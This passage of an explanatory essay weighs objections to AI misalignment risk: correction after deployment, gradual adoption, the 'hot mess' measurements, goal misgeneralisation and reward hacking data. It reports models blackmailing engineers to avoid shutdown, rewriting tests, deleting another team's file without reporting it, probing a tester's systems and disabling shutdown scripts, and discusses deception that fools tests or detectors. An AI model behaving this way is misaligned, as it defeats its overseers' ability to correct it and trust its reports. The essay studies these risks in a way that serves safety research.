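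On MIRI's side, Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would become so good with language so early, before it matched humans in general science. In 2010, Yudkowsky had praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only slightly harder than understanding an English sentence. On that view, an AI would understand its instructions only when it was nearly too powerful to correct.

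Bensinger's argument relies on the assumption that programmers must fix the goal before the system can understand it. Another commenter pointed out that developers of language models can reverse this order. The model first learns from human writing what people value, and the developers then train its behaviour, so they can try to direct it toward a concept it already has.

It is harder to say how much this helps. One commenter summed up Barnett's proposal as code that asks GPT what is good. Someone objected that code could just as easily dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered, and that nobody thinks this would solve the alignment problem. Others replied that a person on the phone would be slow and know little about the decision, while a language model built into the system could use everything the system knew.

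A judge that does well on ordinary cases may also do badly when a powerful system searches for the judge's mistakes. Suppose a language model vets plans and wrongly approves 1 in every 10,000 terrible ones. If 10 terrible plans come up in ordinary use, the chance that it approves any of them is about 0.1%. If a planner submits 100,000 terrible plans because they serve its own goal, the model will approve about 10 on average, and the chance that it approves at least one is over 99.99%. The calculation assumes that the planner has a reason to favour terrible plans, since one looking only for a sensible way to do the task would have stopped searching long before.

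Vojta Kovarik, another commenter, raised a similar worry. He was willing to say that current language models care about our preferences, but thought the question had always been whether powerful systems would care "robustly", which included still behaving well under far more optimisation. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make models that, without extra input or output filters, resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

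Salib and Goldstein agree with Barnett that language models don't fit the older picture. A system that learns by imitating people will tend to pick up roughly human goals along with human reasoning, and they find it hard to imagine one consuming the world to recount a pile of paperclips. But they note that developers now train these models further by rewarding long chains of reasoning that reach correct answers in fields such as mathematics. This is closer to how AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned strategies that no human had taught it, and it could make language models behave less like people.

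### Understanding a rule without following it

A sceptic can still ask whether language models care about what they understand or merely predict what a decent person would say. One of Barnett's commenters asked how anybody could know, and what it would mean for such a claim to be true. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it, but he finds it more plausible that its training worked. He grants that this wouldn't prove that smarter systems will be easy to align.

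Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by testing whether good behaviour carries over to situations the training didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Earlier research had placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some had taken drastic action, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on the paper's three tests.

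Training the model first on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations only reduced its rate of misbehaviour to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much training data it fell to about 1%. But training on cases resembling the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the test would have wrongly thought the problem was nearly solved.

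A different set of examples did better. In these, the AI faced no dilemma itself, and gave thoughtful advice to a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight. These examples matched the best test result with about 1/28 as much data, and the model also did better on the audits.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and revised this advice itself. Given the relevant part of Anthropic's written principles, it could explain very well why someone shouldn't cheat or evade oversight. But without training on that advice, it still gave in to such temptations in about a fifth of test runs. It evidently had much of the understanding it needed, but that understanding didn't reliably govern its behavior, a possibility Pinker's objection doesn't allow for.

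The experiment also gives critics some support, because training closed most of the gap. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame a lack of suitable training examples. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, so when it had to act on its own, it seems to have treated the dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in stories do. Consistent with this, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, the model misbehaved partly because it misread its situation, which is closer to Pinker's blunder of misunderstanding than to a genie that knows and doesn't care.

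Results from another company are less encouraging about how far such training carries over. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early experiments in which a model, partway through its training, read documents that portray AI behaving well or badly. The bad examples made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. On more realistic tests, it made little difference which kind of document the model had read. Kutasov and colleagues had found that the benefits of their own documents survived later training. The two companies used different models and documents, so the results don't contradict each other, but nobody can yet assume that good behaviour taught this way will last.

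Training now rewards language models for doing what people mean, so a model that understands an instruction and ignores it has malfunctioned by the objective standard, much as Loosemore said. But he concluded that such behaviour was extremely implausible in an intelligent machine, and Claude Sonnet 4 behaved this way even though it was intelligent enough to explain what it should have done.

Developers may not need to get an AI's values exactly right. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that they should aim for systems that follow instructions safely, which leaves much more room for error than giving a superintelligence the perfect long-term goal. On this view, the system must above all turn down opportunities to act outside its authority. The room for error is still limited, because a system that took 1% of such opportunities would do so about 10 times in every 1,000.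 The acceptable rate therefore depends on how much damage it could do each time.

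## The objection that a wrong goal would be caught and corrected

Engineers rarely get a product right the first time. They test it, release it and fix the problems they find. Some critics expect the same to happen with AI. They accept that people can give a system a bad objective, so they are not mistaking a wrong goal for a malfunction. But they think somebody would notice the mistake and correct it while the harm was still small.

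Pinker bases this view on the history of safety. He says developers build AI in small steps, design it to satisfy several conditions at once, test it before use and keep adjusting it afterwards. In the early 20th century, Western societies tolerated very large numbers of accidental deaths in factories, homes and vehicles. Governments and engineers then used accident statistics to improve regulations, devices and designs, and death rates fell by more than 95% from their peak, often by 99%. Pinker complains that people who warn about AI ignore this history.

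LeCun applies the same idea to objectives. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he proposed adding terms to an objective whenever bad behaviour appeared. If the AI controlling the dam flooded a town, for example, its engineers would add a penalty for flooded houses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's finding that regularly revising an objective can leave people better off gives this approach some theoretical support.

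Societies have learned from past accidents, but they did so by counting people who had already died. They had time to learn because no single crash or factory fire could kill everyone.

### Agar on second chances

Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, replies to Bostrom that we should expect to solve the problem of controlling AI, even though nobody has solved it yet, because he thinks the solution will come from progress in AI itself. He compares the problem to improving electric car batteries. In 2015, the best electric car could travel 435 km on one charge. It was rational to expect a 600 km battery, even if nobody could yet build one, because designers only had to continue the kind of work they were already doing. It would not be rational to start building cages for a live Tyrannosaurus in the hope that someone would invent time travel.

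His main reason is that the ability to act on goals comes in degrees. Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but couldn't plan a trip there. Agar expects the first AI systems with goals of their own to be clumsy at achieving them, which would give developers plenty of "do overs". He imagines a cancer research system that forms the goal of giving people cancer. A clumsy one might suddenly start recommending tobacco and sunbeds, and its developers would notice and reprogram it.

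Agar doesn't claim the risk is zero. He compares AI research to a morning jog, which slightly raises the chance of a heart attack that day but is usually worth it.

The battery comparison leaves out how much harder it may be to recognise progress in control. An engineer can test a new battery by driving the car until it stops, and the distance is what the customer cares about. Someone checking an AI system's goal usually has only its behaviour to go on, and good behaviour can have causes other than the right goal.

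Agar's examples are also unusually easy to spot. One is a floor-cleaning robot that rams human-sized objects because of a programming glitch, a malfunction that everyone in the room would notice. The cancer system does have a wrong goal, but its advice is plainly harmful from the start. Agar also expects programmers to rewrite "any offending lines of code", which a trained system may not have. No line of code made the CoinRun system run to the right, and the researchers corrected it by changing the training levels, which was easy once they knew what was wrong.

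### Narayanan and Kapoor on gradual adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more detailed case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish misalignment from accidents. In misalignment, they say, the system "works as designed or commanded", but the design or command didn't match what people intended. They understand the fear about wrong goals but reject it because of what they think happens between developing a system in the laboratory and using it in the world.

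AI methods can improve quickly, but turning them into products takes longer, and getting organisations to adopt those products can take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as assessing the risk of crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. AlphaZero could learn a game in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades of a similar cycle of practice and improvement because mistakes on a road are dangerous.

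On this view, nobody would put a paperclip maximiser in charge of anything important. If a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned. Organisations give a system more important work only after it has done well at less important work, so a system that takes orders too literally would fail early.

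Besides testing, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend monitoring, giving each system access only to what it needs, making its actions reversible, and building "resilience", or preparing society to absorb shocks that nobody can predict in detail. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), contrasts resilience with "the false comfort of prediction". Resilience is a good answer to the argument that people can't list everything they care about in advance, because a city with backup power can cope with a blackout whatever the objective of the AI that caused it.

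They argue that markets often reward caution too. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a strong safety culture and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit.

Narayanan and Kapoor use social media as their example of correction working badly. Competition pushed companies toward feeds driven by recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that people can easily trace a transport accident to a faulty product, whereas researchers still dispute what harm the feeds have done. Russell cited the same technology against LeCun as a real case of a wrong objective. Narayanan and Kapoor's own comparison therefore suggests that correction works best when failures are obvious, and that a wrong objective may not produce obvious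 failures.

### Why a wrong goal can look like success

A malfunction usually lowers the output that people monitor, while a wrong goal can raise it. When a broken machine makes fewer bottles, someone comes to repair it. In Wiener's factory, output was high and every machine was running, so the production figures gave no reason to call an engineer. Correction looks easy to people who picture the risk as a malfunction, because they assume that a machine will visibly stop doing its job when something goes wrong.

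An experiment by Shah and colleagues shows that a good score can be misleading. They rewarded an agent for chopping down trees in a small simulated world where trees grew back faster when more were left standing. The agent had to learn as it went, and the world was never reset. At first it chopped so poorly that any improvement increased its reward. The reward peaked just before the agent cut down every tree in most copies of the world, so anyone judging by the score would have thought the agent was doing better than ever.

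After a long period with almost no reward, the agent learned to leave more trees standing, and both the trees and its reward recovered. The critics could fairly call this a wrong goal that experience corrected. But the agent could recover only because a few trees always grew back. When the researchers set the minimum rate of regrowth to zero, the agent still cut down every tree and could not recover.

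Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that Epic, a hospital software company, developed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed very accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tests in effect counted diagnoses doctors had already made as correct predictions by the tool.

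They use this story to explain why organisations are slow to adopt complex models for important decisions. It also shows a system passing its tests for the wrong reason and then reaching patients. People could discover the error by counting missed cases, because sepsis becomes apparent whether or not software predicts it. That would have been much harder if the tool's own reports had been the main evidence of who was ill.

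### Wiener on reacting too late

Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but he worried that they would do so too late. He compared them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who can't stand up because the nerves no longer carry signals about where the limbs are. Likewise, an off switch is little use to someone who doesn't know when to press it.

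The damage depends on how fast it accumulates and how long people take to stop it. With the earlier invented figures, the bottle factory adds 4,000 unsold bottles a day. An owner who checks the warehouse every week finds the problem after 28,000 bottles, while one who waits 180 days finds it after 720,000. If the factory ran 100 times as fast, it would add 720,000 bottles in less than two days and 2.8 million in a week. The owner would have to check 100 times as often to find the problem after the same number of bottles.

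Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most work doesn't require superhuman speed. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people automate the fast parts with narrow tools and keep control of the whole. They also point to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading apparently played a part. The crash led to new curbs, such as circuit breakers, which stop trading automatically when a measurement crosses a set limit.

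This is a strong reply to Wiener, because a circuit breaker acts as fast as the machine and nobody has to understand the problem first. But somebody must choose what it measures, so it has the same weakness Wiener saw in failsafe devices. A limit on warehouse stock would have saved the bottle factory, but an owner who knew to set one might have chosen a better objective.

This reply does not cover Wiener's worst example, the machine trained on war games to launch nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and different pressures.

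### When two systems pass the same tests

Slow, careful testing helps only if good and bad systems behave differently in the tests. Shah and colleagues imagine two very intelligent systems. One does its task as its designers intended. The other pursues a different goal but knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly, so during training it behaves exactly like the first. Even a perfect scoring rule would give both the same score, so it can't determine which one training will produce.

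Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that their system is the deceptive kind. If either kind would pass every test, the chance is still 10% after 1,000 passes. But if a deceptive system had a 1% chance of revealing itself in each test, independently of the others, it would have only a 0.004% chance of passing all 1,000 (0.99 to the power of 1,000). Passing them all would then reduce the developers' estimate from 10% to about 1 in 200,000. If the chance of revealing itself were only 1 in 100,000 per test, the same result would barely change the estimate, from 10% to 9.9%.

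The argument therefore depends on how consistently a system could deceive. The critics' objection can hold even if tests are imperfect, as long as deceptive systems make occasional mistakes and testers recognise them. The fear of deception is justified only if the deception is almost flawless, at least by the time the system has enough power to do serious harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They say developers already test for it, AI can help detect it, and the people checking a system can examine its internal workings. Shah and colleagues also recommend looking inside, because a deceptive system must somehow represent the fact that its behaviour isn't what people want, and researchers can look for that representation. But they warn that using a deception detector of this kind in training might produce a system that deceives the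 detector too.

Carlsmith mentions an experiment in which something similar happened with organisms that had no intelligence. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms and wanted to limit how fast they reproduced. His program paused after each mutation, measured the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing whenever they were in the test environment. Ofria noticed and made the environment harder to recognise. The organisms then evolved to do the things that sped up reproduction only some of the time, so some fast reproducers still passed the test. Ofria caught the problem, as the critics would expect, but his correction led to a subtler version of it.

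A system with a wrong goal can also pass every test without deceiving anyone. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She always met friends in restaurants, so "book a restaurant" and "book whatever she prefers" produced the same bookings. When the pandemic came and she wanted video calls, the assistant would keep pressing her to go to restaurants. She would probably notice and could stop using it. But the error might have been invisible for years, and other systems could have similar errors that all appeared under the same change in conditions. Gradual adoption gives less protection against that, because each system would have performed well under the old conditions before being given more responsibility.

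### The cost of the first serious mistake

People can learn from a mistake only if they are still able to do so afterwards. When a plane crashes or a bridge falls, the damage is limited. Carlsmith thinks a power-seeking system would be more like an engineered virus that has escaped from a laboratory, because it might copy itself and become harder to stop as it spread.

Suppose each serious AI failure has a 1% chance of being irreversible. If engineers need five such failures to learn how to make the technology safe, they have a 95% chance of being able to recover from all of them. If they need 100, the chance falls to 37%. Aviation could learn from many crashes because none of them threatened civilisation.

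Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge several ways their optimism could prove wrong. Competition might be so intense that companies neglect safety. A company might be so large that its mistakes do enormous damage before it goes out of business. Or an AI agent belonging to an obscure company might escape and copy itself. Against the last, they rely mainly on defences outside the AI system, such as better cybersecurity and stronger infrastructure, which would also help against human attackers.

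They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the risk from an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty.

In the meantime, their defences depend on funding. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which also favours resilience, notes that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that some of their proposals would backfire if they were wrong about AI. For example, openly releasing powerful models would spread control more widely and help defenders, but could make a superintelligent system harder to contain.

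### What would favour each side

The two sides make different assumptions about speed, visibility and cost:

| | What the critics must assume | What the concerned side must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | People or automatic safeguards can usually act before the damage becomes very large | Some failures will outrun both |
| Visibility | Wrong goals usually cause noticeable trouble while the stakes are low | Some wrong goals look like success until the stakes are high |
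| First serious mistake | Society can recover and change the system | The damage may be permanent, or the system may resist change |

If a single failure could be catastrophic, the concerned side only has to claim that a few wrong goals behave this way, not most of them. But it has to give some reason to expect those few, and Shah and colleagues say they don't know how likely goal misgeneralisation is in practice. They designed many of their examples to produce it. They suggest changing conditions that stayed fixed in training, measuring how often a wrong goal appears, and checking whether that rate rises or falls as models grow.

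Narayanan and Kapoor make testable predictions. They expect adoption to remain slow in work where mistakes have serious consequences. They also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If organisations gave important decisions to new systems within months, without the earlier stages of testing, a large part of their case would fail. Their case also depends on low-stakes tests staying low-stakes, and the test behind the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion failed to contain its agents.

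Another useful experiment would be to train wrong goals into models and ask people who don't know the goals to find them. If they nearly always succeeded, even with more capable models that had reason to hide their goals, this would be good evidence for the critics. Frequent failures would support the concerned side, as would corrections that removed bad behaviour from one test but left it elsewhere, which happened when Anthropic trained Claude on cases resembling the test.

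A fall in reported incidents would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that developers had corrected the goals, as engineers corrected many dangerous machines in the 20th century, or that systems had learned which misbehaviour goes unnoticed. Carlsmith notes that more capable systems should be better at predicting what people will detect. Penalising a system for lying, for instance, might teach it to avoid only the lies that people would catch.

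## The objection that real failures are breakdowns, and the experiments that test it

Whether people can correct a wrong goal matters less if wrong goals are rarely the problem. Some critics think that when AI systems hurt people, it is mostly because the systems don't work, and that a machine too unreliable to do its job is unlikely to take over the world. These critics are claiming that malfunctions are more likely than wrong goals, not confusing the two, and experiments can test that claim.

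### Products that do not work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) gave an early statement of this view in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. They describe a Michigan system that falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment fraud and drove at least one innocent man into bankruptcy. New York's transit authority went ahead with a facial recognition programme after a trial with a reported error rate of 100%. Idaho set disability assistance with a formula after discarding two-thirds of the records behind it because of data entry errors and figures that made no sense.

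Raji and colleagues complain that scholars and policymakers tend to assume AI products work and then argue about the consequences. They say people who fear misspecified objectives make the same assumption, because they take for granted that the industry can get a system to carry out any clearly stated objective. If the danger is that AI will work too well, they write, "it is a necessary precondition that it works at all".

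This reply was stronger in 2022 than it is now. Some of the models discussed below can reverse-engineer software and exploit security flaws, so they clearly work for some tasks.

The evidence also can't establish that most AI harms are breakdowns. Raji and colleagues started with a database of more than 800 incidents and kept the 283 in which the technology was presented as AI or data-driven and its failure caused the reported harm. These cases show how many kinds of failure there are, but not how common failures are compared with other harms, because the selection excluded harms with other causes.

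Some of the 283 may not be malfunctions in the strict sense either. In one of Raji and colleagues' examples, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take their English exam for a UK visa. It labelled 58% of 58,459 tests "invalid", and the Home Office began cancelling visas. Of the 12,500 people who appealed their immigration decisions, 3,600 won. The researchers class this as a design failure because the system prioritised catching cheats over protecting the innocent, although they can't be sure its developers trained it that way. If they did, the software met an objective that was wrong.

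Official documents have used similarly broad categories. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) classifies "product functionality issues" as malfunctions, including cases where people misunderstand what a product can do.

### The hot mess conjecture

Raji and colleagues were writing about products already in use, whereas the AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) made a prediction about much more intelligent systems. His "hot mess theory" holds that the more intelligent something is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be, meaning that it is harder to explain by a single, consistent goal. People, for example, are apparently the most intelligent animals on the planet, yet they constantly undermine their own plans. Sohl-Dickstein argued that language models often act differently because of chance or small changes in wording, and that when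 they misbehave, it is almost never because they are pursuing some other clearly defined goal.

To test the idea, he recruited 14 scientists he knew. Some of them drew up a list of 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence and six ranked it by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Within each category, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

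Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment and gave several reasons for caution. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood the coherence question differently. People might also rate a clever animal as incoherent because they can't follow what it is doing.

If the theory is right, it partly addresses the worry that wrong goals are hard to detect. A coherent system with a slightly wrong goal might seem cooperative until the difference mattered, but an incoherent one would show its faults throughout its development.

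But a less coherent system isn't necessarily less effective, as Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged. He suggested that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. With invented numbers, a system with a capability of 100 that applies half of it coherently has an effective capability of 50, while one with a capability of 1,000 that applies a fifth of it coherently has an effective capability of 200. The second system is less coherent but four times as effective. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* therefore recommends asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings, rather than how coherent it is.

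### Consistent errors and scattered errors

Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein and several other researchers replaced the opinion survey with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used a standard piece of statistics that splits a system's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the system's average result and the target. Variance measures how widely its results scatter around their own average.

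Suppose a machine should put 500 ml into every bottle. A consistent machine always puts in 510 ml. An erratic one puts in 490 ml half the time and 510 ml the other half, so it is right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 ml. Both are 10 ml off every time, so both have a mean squared error of 100. A third machine, which alternates between 498 ml and 514 ml, has the same mean squared error, partly because its average is too high and partly because its output varies.

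| Machine | Fills (ml) | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 510, 510 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Erratic | 490, 510 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Mixed | 498, 514 | 36 | 64 | 100 | 64% |

The consistent machine seems to be aiming at the wrong target, while the erratic one looks broken. Hägele and colleagues call the share in the last column "error-incoherence". They treat a low share as a sign of systematic misalignment and a high one as a sign of a hot mess.

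But the measure can't show why an error is consistent. The machine that always pours 510 ml might have a valve that closes late, which would be an ordinary malfunction.

### What the measurements found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. They generally gave each model the same task at least 30 times and compared the results. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety.

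Their most robust finding was that the longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which might explain this, but longer attempts at the same question were also more inconsistent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. In one example, Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time they asked it about being disconnected. One would expect a fixed survival instinct to produce more consistent answers, though a model's answers about disconnection may not reliably predict what it would do.

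The results for model size were less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, they tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As they made the models larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning the models learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

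Hägele and colleagues suggest in a summary of the work that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like AIs pursuing goals that nobody trained them to pursue. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Developers can reduce scatter by averaging several attempts, but the consistent error remains. Averaging 16 independent fills from the mixed machine would cut the variance from 64 to 4 and leave the bias² at 36, so variance would make up only 10% of the error. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini. Averaging doesn't work for an agent that deletes a file or sends a payment, because the agent can't take the action 32 times and average the results.

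The experiments also leave out Wiener's problem almost entirely. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people intended. These correspond roughly to the objective standard and the goal standard. They chose tasks with clear right answers, so they believe the second gap was negligible. They worry that where the objective is wrong, this gap will dominate as models become more capable and their other errors shrink. If the bottling machine's makers had mistakenly set the target at 510 ml, better engineering would make it pour 510 ml more reliably.

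For this reason, Hägele and colleagues think their results make research on reward hacking and misspecified objectives relatively more important. The results give some support to the case against fearing a system that learns a goal of its own, but they are not evidence against the bottle factory scenario.

### A dispute over the word "incoherent"

The strongest criticism appeared in the post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, whose title refers to the Anthropic programme that supported the research. Its author objects that "incoherent" ordinarily means muddled and ineffective, while the measure describes only the make-up of a system's remaining errors. An excellent system with tiny errors could score as highly incoherent if those errors were random. A rock would score as perfectly coherent because it does the same thing whatever it is asked.

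One commenter added that the best strategy in some games is to be unpredictable. Someone playing rock-paper-scissors against a strong opponent should choose at random, and a measure that compared moves across games would make perfect play look like confusion. Another commenter thought the main finding was obvious, because harder tasks cause more mistakes, and those mistakes will raise the share of error that comes from variance unless consistent misbehaviour rises too. The comparison between attempts at the same question partly answers this objection, since the difficulty there was fixed.

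The post's author later commented that a deceptive system could look "incoherent" but friendly while researchers were measuring it, by making ordinary random mistakes and saving its consistent misbehaviour for later.

One defender of the research argued that scattered failures are still some evidence against a system having excellent abilities and the wrong goal. Such a system should fail consistently, like the CoinRun agent that kept running past the coin. But the defender thought a well-calibrated summary would call the research "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI.

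A reply on behalf of the researchers accepted part of the criticism, acknowledging that the term "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that some of their writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", which is clearer, though a hurried reader could still think it means the model is too confused to be dangerous.

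### Small experiments with the wrong goal

The goal misgeneralisation experiments are direct evidence against this objection. Besides the agent that followed the wrong bot and the one that cut down all the trees, Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a simple world with monsters. It gained a point for each apple and lost one for each collision with a monster. It could also pick up shields, which earned no points but protected it.

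They trained the agent in rounds of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always around, so collecting shields made sense. In tests of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It could still move around and pick things up, but it used those abilities to collect shields it no longer needed.

Training in rounds of 100 steps fixed the problem, because the agent then learned what to do once the monsters had gone. The experiment doesn't show how often a more capable system would fail this way, and nothing in it suggests that the agent would have resisted the extra training.

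### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, researchers no longer needed toy environments to find capable systems doing the wrong thing, because language models were cheating on ordinary programming tasks. A model that rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes has to understand the test, find a way to change it and carry out the change. Each step takes some skill, so the model hasn't simply broken down.

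*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects many of the measurements. Rogero wrote it for MIRI, which has long argued that AI is dangerous, and it concentrates on models that cheat, but most of the figures come from other organisations. One set comes from a 2025 experiment by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Reward hacking occurred in 80% of attempts under the original instructions, and adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%. The rate was 95% when the model was asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, and 70% when it was told that its work would help research on Alzheimer's disease.

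The differences between these rates may not mean much. If METR had made 20 attempts with each wording, for example, 80% would be 16 attempts and 95% would be 19. But none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour.

In June 2026, the software company Cursor had an AI auditor examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a set of programming problems. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successes, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Someone who saw only the pass rate would have mistaken those retrieved solutions for programming skill.

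Other research has looked at whether models learn to pursue the score itself. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI, trained OpenAI's o3 on information about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward. When these conflicted, o3 strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and increasingly so as training went on. This is closer to evidence of a wrong goal than a count of cheating attempts is, because the experiment set what people wanted against what scored well.

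The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied how AI models behaved in hacking tests, where they had to break into simulated computer systems. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked sometimes broke the rules, for instance by searching the internet for the answer or attacking a computer that wasn't the target. When AISI asked the models about this afterwards, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. AISI thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules rather than knowingly ignored them.

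In one case, AISI set up a task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a way to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The test had malfunctioned, but the model was working hard, and rather resourcefully, toward a result it couldn't get honestly.

This evidence doesn't settle whether more capable models will cheat more. Rogero reports that Cursor found they generally did, except for OpenAI's GPT models. The test ImpossibleBench found the same, except for Claude models, while another test, SpecBench, found the opposite. AISI saw no clear trend, but it points out that the consequences could grow even if the rate of cheating stays the same, because a more capable model may find ways to cheat that are more damaging and harder to detect.

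Rates also differ greatly between models on sale at the same time. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a comparison that the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026. It used 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* also reports the lowest rates below, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also reports the highest.

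| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one scenario, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

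The critics can reasonably find the table encouraging, because OpenAI got its model's cheating rate below 1% in these scenarios. Cheating therefore isn't an unavoidable result of making models capable, and engineers can evidently reduce it. People concerned about AI risk can reply that even a low rate adds up. An agent with 20 opportunities to cheat each day would cheat about once every six days at a rate of 0.8%, and 12 or 13 times a day at 62.8%.

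There are also reasons to be cautious about the ranking. Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, and more capable models may be better at recognising one, so a low rate of cheating in a test may not hold outside it. That suspicion had already arisen over an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reported that Astra was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the improvement was smaller in more realistic settings, where the two models misbehaved at comparable rates.

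Even a very high rate of cheating wouldn't show that a model is likely to seek power over people. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that evidence of specification errors can show how systems can fail without showing how likely extinction is. A model that steals the answers to a programming test has competently pursued the wrong thing, which is one step in the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. The other steps, such as long-term planning and resistance to correction, need separate evidence.

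### When the instructions are to blame

Some apparent cases of a wrong goal turn out to be cases of unclear instructions. The best-known example comes from experiments by Palisade Research, which Boudry's readers raised with him. Palisade gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models disabled the shutdown script and carried on.

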